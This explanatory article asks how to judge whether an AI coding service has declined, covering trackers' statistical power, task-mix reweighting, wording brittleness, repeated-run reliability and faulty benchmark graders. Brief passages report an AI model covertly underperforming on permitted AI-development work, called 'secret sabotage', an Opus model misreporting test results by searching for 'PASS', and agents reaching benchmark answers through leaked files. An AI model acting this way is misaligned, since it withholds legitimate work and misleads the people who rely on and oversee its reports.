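Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, grew after the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model in September 2025, although OpenAI saw no decline in its own use or in its main product statistics. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that a dedicated team had found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug that made replies switch language in mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Quality also fell each time the harness replaced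 a long conversation with a summary to free up space, and a growing share of sessions used this process, called compaction.

Over the same period, more people were connecting additional tools to Codex. Changes in use like this can make a service less reliable for someone without any new fault, because the person gradually asks for harder things.

OpenAI's inquiry did not find every fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, traces another to a security change that first shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The developer reported the cause, with a way to reproduce it, on 8 January 2026.

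### Incidents since May 2026

According to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of Codex acknowledged on 15 May 2026 that GPT-5.5 had performed worse there for the past two days because of two bugs. The next day, he or she announced that the bugs were fixed.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that deliberately reduced the model's abilities for people developing frontier language models, for instance when they worked on training pipelines or chip designs. Users could not see when these safeguards applied. Critics called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). Dent's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (2026) also reported the reversal. A general benchmark would probably have missed the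 limit because it applied to one kind of work.

The same month brought a change that everyone knew about, when a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 on 12 June. Until 1 July, its users in Claude Code fell back on an older model, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption as a natural experiment. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports that merge rates, which measure how much of developers' code a project accepts, barely changed. Five upgrades during 2026 brought no reliable rise in merged work either. Perhaps the developers made up for the weaker model by correcting more of its output themselves. If so, the merge rate would be a poor way to detect a decline that the developers could notice.

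Complaints continued through the summer. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude, but the latest models are slowly ruining it*, wrote in July that for some weeks Claude had been misreading requests and suspecting bad intentions more than before. In September, Hacker News users called the new Fable 5.1 "absolutely horrendous" while others defended it, according to The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026). One complaint about an Opus model was more useful than the rest because it described a failure that an engineer can try to reproduce, rather than a general impression of decline. The model had run a set of tests, searched the results for the word "PASS" and overlooked the tests that failed.

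### How much a wave of complaints tells you

A wave of complaints can follow a real decline in the service or occur without one, and a real decline can also pass without a wave of complaints. By the companies' own accounts, the complaints about Claude in 2025 and about Claude Code in 2026 followed real declines, while those of August 2024 apparently did not. These cases are too few to calculate how often such complaints are accurate.

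Companies choose which waves of complaints to investigate and which findings to publish. A finding of "no change" is also only as reliable as the investigation that produced it. If Anthropic had stopped investigating in 2025 and 2026 when its first evaluations showed nothing wrong, both episodes would now count as false alarms. Harmful changes that nobody complained about are missing from the record.

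Investigators can also wrongly blame a change to the service. Operators change their services all the time, so a search after any wave of complaints will probably find a recent change, whether or not it caused the trouble. OpenAI's Codex team reviewed more than 100 code changes in one component alone and found a difference in how it encoded requests, two extra newline characters, which had no effect.

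The chance that a wave of complaints reflects a harmful change to the service depends heavily on how often waves occur without one. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful change occurs in one month out of ten, and that 80% of those months bring a wave of complaints. If 30% of ordinary months also bring one, then 100 months will contain 8 waves with a real cause and 27 without, so a given wave has a 23% chance of reflecting a harmful change. If only 5% of ordinary months bring a wave, the chance rises to 64%. Nobody has the records needed to tell which figure is closer to the truth, so the sensible response to a wave is to test the service.

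### How large a change a test can detect

How useful such a test is depends on its statistical power, the probability that it will detect a real change of a given size. MarginLab, an independent group, runs a public tracker that tests Claude Code on programming tasks every day. In January 2026, the tracker used 50 tasks a day and compared the results with a baseline pass rate of 58%.

Chance alone makes a daily result based on 50 tasks vary. At a true rate of 58%, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points. The usual 95% threshold is 1.96 times that, or about 14 points, so a daily result counts as a significant fall only at 44% or lower. Even a real fall of 14 points would cross the threshold on only about half of all days. The true rate would have to drop by nearly 20 points to give an 80% chance of detecting the fall on a single day.

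Smaller changes require far more runs. To detect a fall from a baseline b to a new rate r with 80% power, the number of runs needed is roughly

n = (1.96 × √(b(1 − b)) + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r)))² ÷ (b − r)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. For a fall from 58% to 54%, n is about 1,200, which takes 24 days at 50 tasks a day. This is enough only if the baseline is known exactly. If the tester has to estimate it from a sample of the same size, they need about 2,400 runs in each period.

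Halving the change to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the difference in the denominator is squared. If the 3% drop that Anthropic found in April 2026 was three percentage points, MarginLab's tracker would have needed about 2,100 runs, or six weeks, to detect it, but the faulty prompt was in use for only four days.

When developers criticized the tracker's design in January 2026, one of the creators of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, recommended 300 tasks and five to ten runs a day, because even an overloaded server can shift the results of a small sample. MarginLab's developers agreed that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful and preferred weekly totals, but said that 50 tasks a day would already cost $100 to $150 at API prices. Daily checks can also mislead, because even if nothing changes, the score will fall below the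 44% threshold on about one day in 30. A month of them is therefore more likely than not to produce at least one false alarm.

During the same discussion, a member of the Claude Code team disclosed a harness fault that entered the service on 26 January and that Anthropic removed on 28 January. This does not confirm the decline the tracker reported, because a two-day fault could not by itself have lowered a 30-day average from 58% to 54%. Even if every task had failed on both days, the average would have dropped by slightly less than four points. The fault may have contributed to a few bad days, but a longer decline would need another explanation, which could simply be chance.

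The formula also assumes each run is an independent draw. If a tracker repeats the same tasks every day, the noise may be smaller, because many tasks always succeed or always fail. Suppose 24 of the 50 tasks always pass, 16 always fail, and 10 pass half the time. The average is still 58%, but the daily standard error is about 3 points instead of 7. The drawback is that a modest decline might affect only the ten variable tasks.

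LiveNerf, a newer tracker, is built around such variable tasks. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes putting 2,336 questions to Claude Opus 5.5 four times each. The model was consistently right or wrong on about 97% of them. The tracker uses a fixed panel of 78 questions drawn from the rest, and has run them daily since 24 September 2026.

Accuracy did not change significantly over three consecutive ten-day periods, measuring 58.4%, 59.2% and 57.1%. The panel could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more over ten days, so it could easily have missed a smaller decline.

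NinjaHawk also tested the tracker by making the service worse on purpose. Lowering the effort from high to medium reduced accuracy by 4.2 points, but with a standard error of 3.9, the drop was too uncertain to count as detection. The model also produced 26% fewer tokens, which was a much clearer signal. Substituting the older Opus 5 reduced accuracy by 3.8 points with a standard error of 6.3, so the two models could not be reliably distinguished by their scores, though the older one produced about 23% fewer tokens.

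The two trackers also measure different things. MarginLab always uses the newest Claude Code release and the best current model, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. Its results include the effects of harness changes that reach ordinary users, but a drop in its scores could come from either the model or the harness. NinjaHawk keeps the harness version, prompts and settings fixed, so changes in the model are easier to isolate, but it can't detect changes in the public harness. A tracker with a fixed harness would have missed faults like those in Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

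### Checks a user can make

A user who suspects a change can start by checking whether the model name, application release number and test date match those used for the benchmark score. Release notes can reveal changes to defaults, though operators leave things out. OpenAI admitted that its notes on the sycophantic update contained too little information.

Status pages mostly record problems other than a drop in answer quality. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), posted on 27 November, reported an elevated number of errors on requests, not poorer answers. In 2025, Anthropic's public incident record on answer quality began about a month after the first fault.

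The next things to check are the effort level, stored memory, connected tools and the length of the conversation. OpenAI's Codex team advised users to keep their setups simple and start new conversations often. If the old quality returns in a short, new session at the old effort level, the cause was probably the effort level or the length of the conversation.

The most informative check is to rerun saved prompts with the same attachments and settings, and compare the new answers with the old. Someone should mark both sets without knowing which is which. Only prompts that succeeded one time and failed the other help detect a change. If the service hasn't changed, each of these is as likely to have gone from failure to success as from success to failure. If there are five and all went from success to failure, the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard, because chance alone would make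 all five go in the same direction 6% of the time. With six, that probability falls to 3%, which meets the standard.

Rerunning saved prompts is a fair test only if the user saved them without regard to how well they had gone. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of answering each prompt correctly, and the user keeps only the prompts it got right. About 30% of those will fail on a second attempt, so the service will seem to have declined even if it hasn't changed.

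Trying another access route can then help locate a fault. In August 2025, the same request would have been far less likely to hit a fault on Vertex AI than in Claude Code, and in April 2026 the API was unaffected. A difference between two routes does not prove a recent change, because one route's harness may always have given better results. But if old prompts still work as well as they did, using the same route and settings, a change in the service is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

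## Matching the test to the user's tasks, wordings and repeated use

If the service hasn't changed, the next step is to compare the benchmark's tasks with the user's. They can differ in kind, wording and conditions of use. A benchmark also usually runs each task once, whereas a user may need the same job done every day. The mix of tasks is the easiest difference to correct for, because published scores and some arithmetic are often enough.

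### Reweighting a score to the user's mix of tasks

Every overall score reflects a mix of tasks, even if nobody chose it deliberately. If a test has 900 questions of one kind and 100 of another, the first kind counts nine times as much. To estimate how the model would do on a different mix, apply the earlier sum for failure probability to kinds of task instead of single requests, counting successes instead of failures:

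expected success rate = Σ w(i) × s(i), added up over every kind of task i

Here w(i) is the share of the user's requests that are of kind i, and s(i) is the model's score on that kind. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose the benchmark in the running case has 900 short factual questions, of which the model fails 2%, and 100 questions about long documents, of which it fails 32%. That makes 18 + 32 = 50 failures in 1,000 questions, or 5%. If 35% of a user's requests are about long documents and the rest are short factual questions, the expected failure rate is 0.65 × 2% + 0.35 × 32% = 12.5%, or one in eight. Both rates would be correct, and the task mix alone would explain the difference.

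The reweighted figure has a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 for the original score, because much of it depends on only 100 questions.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, built a fuller method, HIP-LLM, around this weighted sum. One of their examples uses two reading tests. BoolQ asks yes/no questions about short passages, and RACE-H asks multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The formula gives these expected success rates:

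| Share of BoolQ and RACE-H tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 48% and 52% (the sizes of the two tests) | 72% | 87% |
| 10% and 90% | 59% | 85% |

A user with the first mix would find the two models about equally good, and a user with the last would see a gap of 26 points. Moving a share of the requests from one kind of task to another changes a model's expected rate by that share times the difference between its scores on the two kinds. Going from the first mix to the last moves 80% of the requests, which lowers GPT-4o's expected rate by 0.8 × 35.7, or about 29 points, and Sonnet 4.5's by only about 5. A user therefore needs to know their mix accurately only if the model's scores differ widely between kinds of task.

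These mixes are illustrative. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no records of real use, and they warn that a large test is no substitute for such records in a real deployment. GPT-4o's score of 55.2% on RACE-H is also doubtful. The paper's table gives the smaller GPT-4o mini 82.0% on the same test, but its description of the graphs places GPT-4o above GPT-4o mini. If the 55.2% is a mistake, GPT-4o's reliability may depend much less on the mix than the example suggests, although the method of calculation would still be sound.

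HIP-LLM adds two things to the weighted sum. It groups related kinds of task, such as two sorts of programming, so that results on one inform the estimate for the other when data are scarce. It also starts from a range of prior beliefs, so it produces a range of estimates. The method assumes that every task begins in a fresh session, so it does not apply to long conversations or to most work by agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools.

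Reweighting can't account for tasks missing from the benchmark. If 20% of a user's requests are of a kind that nobody tested, the model might fail all of them or none, so the expected failure rate could fall anywhere in a 20-point range. The formula also assumes that the user's tasks of each kind are as hard as the benchmark's. If this user's documents are longer or messier than those in the test, 12.5% is too low.

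### Where a real task mix could come from

One person could estimate their mix of tasks most directly from their own history, by drawing 100 past requests at random and sorting them into kinds. If 35 of them concern long documents, the estimated share is 35%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. An error that large would change the expected failure rate in the running case by about 3 points either way.

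The operator's logs are the obvious source of data on how a group of users uses a model, but outsiders rarely have access to them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also suggest using published reports on user behaviour, and consider OpenAI's report on ChatGPT the most comprehensive data on how groups of people use it. But such reports describe broad groups, and a tax lawyer's requests may be very different from the average.

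Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, points out that some important kinds of task appear too rarely in such records to estimate their share, and that privacy rules limit how closely an assessor can describe an individual's use. The records also omit requests users have stopped making. A lawyer who gave up asking for case citations after the service invented two will have few citation requests on record. Reweighting by that record would give a low failure rate, even though the lawyer has good reason to call the service unreliable for legal research.

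Zhao suggests using logs for common kinds of task and collecting more data on rare tasks where failure would be serious. If the share of each task is still uncertain, an assessor can work with a range of plausible mixes. In the running case, if long documents make up between 25% and 45% of the user's requests, the expected failure rate is between 9.5% and 15.5%. That whole range is above the benchmark's 5%, so the user should expect a higher failure rate than the benchmark's even without knowing their exact mix.

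### Fresh test sessions and personal accounts

A chat application may also give the model stored facts about the user, past conversations or search history, while testers use fresh sessions with no record of earlier conversations.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, compared the answers people got through their own accounts with answers from the API. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds people for studies. Each participant logged in, pasted in the researchers' prompts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers asked participants to use GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and sent the same prompts repeatedly to both models through the API.

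Answers varied more between people's accounts than between API calls on all nine recommendation prompts, by each of three measures of variety. When asked to recommend five companies, the API version named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, while personal accounts named them 35% and 37% of the time. On one medical question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the personal accounts together gave all four possible answers.

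This is good evidence that behaviour differs, but weak evidence about how often the models fail. A wider range of recommended companies or restaurants isn't a fault and may be what users want. Only four of the 13 prompts came from benchmarks, two from MMLU and two from a test of moral judgement. The study used these four because their answers already varied in API calls, so the results can't show how much a typical benchmark score would change. The chat application's harness also differs from the API in ways other than the user's history, so personalisation may not explain the whole difference.

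Wang and colleagues used simulated users to test whether personalisation affects scores. They placed either real conversations from a public collection or a short personal profile before 514 MMLU questions, with ten simulated users of each type. Scores varied more between these users than between repeated API runs. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, some simulated users' scores fell entirely below the range of the ordinary runs. The researchers compare the size of the variation with the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on a public ranking, and conclude that personalisation could reorder the ranking completely. That would happen only if personalisation affected models differently, since an equal drop for every model would leave the order unchanged.

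A shift of three or four points would explain only part of the gap between 5% and 12.5% in the running case. The user can test their own account by sending the same prompts once in their usual setup and once with memory switched off.

### Different wordings of the same request

Whether a model handles a request correctly can also depend on the wording. Zhao treats wording separately from the task mix and adds a second set of frequencies to the operational profile, describing how the users in question word each request. An assessor needs both sets but must not count the same variation twice. If the test requests are a random sample of what users typed, they already include the users' wordings.

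*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy usually moved by 5 points or less. But for some models, up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong when the researchers compared the result for the original wording with the majority result across all wordings. Many of these changes cancelled out in the average.

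A small change in accuracy can also be a large change in the failure rate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models averaged lower accuracy across the wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 89.7%, so its failure rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. The models may have done better on the original questions because they had seen them in training, as the questions are well known. Some paraphrases may also have changed the question slightly, since human annotators agreed with the automatic check of meaning on 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. However, the study's conclusions held under a stricter check.

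In a larger study, *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) introduced a measure of this kind of variation called accessibility. A question's accessibility, A, is the probability that the model answers it correctly when someone picks one of its equivalent wordings at random. They estimate A as the share of tested wordings that the model answers correctly. If it answers six wordings out of ten correctly, A is about 0.6.

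Two further measures describe what happens when the model meets k wordings of the same question:

Access@k = average over questions of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@k = average over questions of A^k

Access@k is the chance that at least one of k wordings of a question gets a right answer, and Reliable@k is the chance that all of them do. If the model answers 60% of a question's wordings correctly (A = 0.6), Access@5 is 99% but Reliable@5 is only 8%. A user who can recognise a wrong answer and rephrase the question will almost always get a right one within five tries. If a company's customers each ask the question in their own words, the model will give two in five of them a wrong answer.

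The study tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, general knowledge and the use of software tools. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, changing the structure in some and the tone in others, for example to formal or casual. The researchers removed near-copies and used two other models to check that the meaning was the same. Each question they kept had at least five valid wordings, and typically seven to ten.

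Many questions were brittle, meaning that the model answered some wordings correctly and others wrongly. For the median model, 55% of questions were brittle in TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), 37% in MMLU, and 20% to 24% in the two mathematics tests and the tool test. On about 15% of TruthfulQA questions, the median model's result on the official wording was also misleading, because it was the opposite of its result on most of the paraphrases.

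Faghih and colleagues then looked at 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by 2 points or less. In 53% of the pairs, one model was better if a single success in five wordings was enough (Access@5), and the other was better if all five had to succeed (Reliable@5). The most extreme pair was Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. Their averages differed by at most 0.1 points, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

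The 53% is less surprising than it sounds, because reversals are to be expected among nearly tied models. For any question, Access@2 and Reliable@2 add up to 2A, since 1 − (1 − A)² + A² = 2A. If two models have the same average accessibility, the one that leads on one measure must trail by the same amount on the other. The same trade-off tends to appear at k = 5. Many of the reversals in the study were also tiny. Both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs, and both were statistically significant in eight of those.

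Rewording mostly doesn't change the ranking of models whose scores are further apart. The models fall in almost the same order whether ranked by accuracy on the original wording or by average accessibility. Wording therefore matters most to someone choosing between two models with similar scores, or trying to explain why a particular request keeps failing.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the researchers checked whether chance alone explained the variation. They tested four models on seven wordings of each question, with five attempts at each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers were more likely to differ in correctness if they came from different wordings than if they came from the same one. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. Repeating one fixed prompt therefore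 makes a model look more dependable than it is for people who phrase things differently. Spreading five attempts over five wordings, instead of repeating one, lowered the chance that all five would succeed by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points.

Most of the models in both studies are small or older, such as Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 and GPT-3.5, and the newest named in the larger study's results is GPT-5.4 mini, so the figures may overstate how brittle the leading models of late 2026 are. A model generated the paraphrases, and nobody knows how closely they resemble what users type. Real requests use different words, but they also contain misspellings and leave out details.

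The layout of a prompt can matter as much as its wording. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small open models to classify single sentences, such as news items by topic. Moving the instruction ahead of the text, away from the final question, lowered accuracy in all ten combinations of model and classification test, by between 6 and 47 percentage points. In the worst case, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy at sorting news items fell from 74.7% to 27.6%. The same change made little difference on two reasoning tests. Larger models were not clearly more robust, but all the models tested had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, so this finding can't be extended to the much larger models behind most chat services.

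A user can check whether the wording or the task caused a failure by rewording the request four or five ways and sending each version in a new conversation. If most versions succeed, the official test may have used a wording that works, while the user's usual wording does not. If they all fail, the problem is probably the task.

### Solving the same task every time

A model can also succeed on one attempt at a prompt and fail on another. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that a model succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this is p^k. A benchmark's pass^k is the average over its tasks. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

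Two models can both score 80% in different ways. Model A always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, while Model B solves each task 80% of the time.

| Attempts at the same task (k) | A: all succeed | B: all succeed | A: at least one succeeds | B: at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% | 80% | over 99.9% |
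| 10 | 80% | 11% | 80% | over 99.9% |

A single run of the benchmark can't distinguish these models, but their users would describe them very differently. Someone who needs the same report every Monday will find that Model A either always produces it or never does. Model B will get the report wrong about once every five weeks, whoever the user is, so its users will mostly agree that it is erratic. Model A's users will disagree about its reliability, though each may be accurately describing their own experience.

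The difference between the two models disappears for someone who never repeats a task. If a person sends five different tasks drawn at random from the benchmark, either model has a 0.8^5, or 33%, chance of succeeding at all five. The ordinary success rate is therefore enough for unrelated requests, but pass^k is the right measure for repeated work.

An overall score still sets limits on pass^k. If a model's average success rate is a, pass^k must be between a^k and a. With an average of 80%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33% to 80%, but with an average of 99%, it must be between 95% and 99%. Inconsistency therefore matters less as a model approaches a perfect score on the tasks in question.

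### Repeated runs of AI agents

The most detailed measurements of repeated use come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study of agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark it used, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, many of which require web browsing. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the rest.

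Their overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

| Part | What the researchers did | Main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, combined with how similar the agent's actions and costs were between runs |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and changed data formats | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
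| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was | 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure |

They report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some attempts but not others. They usually coped with faulty tools and altered data formats, but some lost much more accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing the tasks they got right from those they got wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because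 larger models have more ways of tackling a task.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the latest figures, with accuracy ranging from 16.7% to 80.0% across 15 agents and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability. When it had solved one task and failed another, it gave the solved task the higher confidence only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so its stated confidence would barely help a user decide which answers to check. Rewording the instructions lowered the agents' accuracy by between 4% and 24% of its normal level. The newest models in the tracker include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover the Claude Fable models.

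The claim that reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy needs some care, because the two scales are not comparable. An agent that always reported 50% confidence would score 0.75 on predictability, and every agent in the table scores at least 0.84 on robustness, so the overall reliability score has little room to vary. More accurate agents still tend to score higher on it, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents, though the gains are small and uneven.

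The consistency measure also depends on accuracy. For example, an agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent. In the tracker, the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while an agent that succeeds about half the time has the lowest score, 0.55. Running each task only five times also inflates the scores of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would average 0.2 rather than 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by chance.

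Four outside readers independently told the Princeton researchers about an error in the original formula. It gave a score of zero to every task unless all five runs had the same result, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. The researchers have corrected the formula. They also found three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, including a file in a folder the agents had access to and copies of the test online, and have closed all three.

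Each benchmark also ran in only one harness, and another harness could give different results. The τ-bench figures are imprecise because they come from only 26 tasks. If those tasks are a sample of a wider set, a score of 80% would have a standard error of nearly 8 points. Running each task five times reduces the noise within tasks but doesn't increase the number of tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections to measuring reliability separately from accuracy. The first is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that never fails, but argue that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks, where two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. The limits on pass^k support this argument for tasks on which a model scores 80%, but much less for tasks on which it scores 99%. The second objection is that consistency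 isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time isn't much use. They agree, and suggest that people weight each measure to suit their purpose.

The right weights depend largely on what happens to a wrong answer. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can reject a bad one and try again, so one success in several attempts may be enough. If an airline's AI agent issues refunds that nobody checks, every attempt has to succeed. A 90% success rate might satisfy the programmer but be unacceptable to the airline, even if both use the same model for equally difficult tasks.

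## Checking what the benchmark counts as a success

Even if a benchmark contains the user's kinds of task in the right proportions, its scorer may apply a standard that the user would not accept. If the scorer passes a share *a* of bad answers and rejects a share *r* of good ones, a model with a true success rate of *s* will score

measured score = s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × a

In the running example, the benchmark score is 95%, while the user's tally suggests a success rate of 87.5%. If the scorer never rejects a good answer, it would have to pass 60% of the bad ones to explain the whole gap (0.875 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.95). That would be surprising for short questions with a known answer. For longer work, scoring errors can be large enough to explain at least part of such a gap.

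### Wrong answer keys

If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A model that gets 2% of the questions wrong will score about 93%, so most of its recorded failures will be mistakes in the key. When scores level off in this range, developers often assume that only such mistakes remain and move on to a harder test, leaving any real failures undetected.

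Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked the questions and answer keys of 15 older benchmarks, using random samples of the larger ones. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. If only the key was wrong, they corrected it. They removed questions that contradicted themselves, lacked necessary information or had several reasonable answers. One arithmetic question included the words "You had 14 bags" of cookies and then asked how many bags there were, but the answer in the key was 2. Another had ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty later. The researchers call the cleaned sets platinum benchmarks, on which a fully reliable model should score 100%.

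In the 14 text benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected the answer key for another 26, so 11% were faulty. For GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the paper's text gives an error rate of 5%, but its table lists 27 faulty questions out of 300, or 9%. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* also mentions 5% but counts 88 invalid questions out of 997, or about 9%.

The cleaning had very different effects on different benchmarks:

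| Benchmark | Questions before and after cleaning | Average failures per model before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 and 184 | 26.4 | 2.3 |
| SVAMP (simple mathematics) | 300 and 273 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 and 274 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 and 195 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

About nine in ten apparent failures on HotpotQA came from faults in the benchmark, whereas about nine in ten on the Winograd questions were real model errors. A near-perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the remaining failures come from the model or the benchmark.

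Some of the real failures were on very easy questions. In one question, someone stirred coffee with a pen and found that "it got full of ink", and most of the models answered that "it" was the pen. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number, and did so in 20% of problems constructed so that the answer was a prime number.

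Vendrow and colleagues tested models available up to January 2025, so these failures don't describe current models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* similarly complains that people shared a 2024 Apple study of simple mathematical failures as though it still applied. But the faults in the benchmarks remain until someone corrects them.

The cleaning could not catch a wrong answer in the key if every model gave that same answer, so the counts of faulty questions are minimums. It also removed ambiguous questions, which real users often ask, so a perfect platinum score would not show that a model handles them well.

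Faulty grading can also change how models rank. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second after reviewers revised the benchmark, according to Stanford AI Lab. When one public leaderboard ran the benchmark, about 30 of the first 100 questions had problems, 28 of them caused by automatic grading. A grader might accept "4" but reject "$4.00". The lab uses statistics to find suspect questions, for instance by flagging those that generally strong models fail more often than weak ones. On the benchmark where this worked best, out of nine, human experts confirmed that 84% of the flagged questions were invalid.

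Difficult benchmarks are especially likely to contain wrong answer keys if their makers keep only the questions that models fail, because models fail questions with wrong keys as well as hard ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition test built in this way. For 32% of the images taken from the original ImageNet collection, none of the accepted answers was correct. Correcting the answer keys changed the best model's accuracy by only about 1 point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places in the ranking.

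### Work that passes the tests but not a professional's review

Programming benchmarks usually have no single right answer, so they count a model's code as a success if it passes a set of tests. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites research in which many changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, behaved differently from the original human-written fix.

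In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how professionals judge AI-written code, using SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it or ask for revisions, and gave their main reason.

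Maintainers don't always agree with one another, even about good work. To measure this disagreement, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR then treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose changes the reviewers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. They would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points, which implies that they accepted a little under 40% of the test-passing changes. The adjustment assumes that reviewers turn down good AI-written changes as often as good human-written ones. But the human-written changes were already part of the projects. If the maintainers recognised some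 of them, the 68% is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low.

METR's adjusted figures also give a rough value for *a* in the formula above. The tests passed about 35% of the changes that maintainers would have rejected. A scorer that passed the same share of failures would report a true failure rate of 7.7% as 5%, which would account for about a third of the gap in the running case. This is only an illustration, since the share depends on the model and the kind of work.

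The maintainers rejected some changes for not fixing the problem and others for breaking other code. Many other changes more or less worked, but the maintainers rejected them for poor quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions. Hardly more of Claude Opus 4's changes were accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but a substantial number failed only on quality where the older model's had failed the tests. Style does not seem to explain the whole gap, because the scores were still roughly half the test scores when METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

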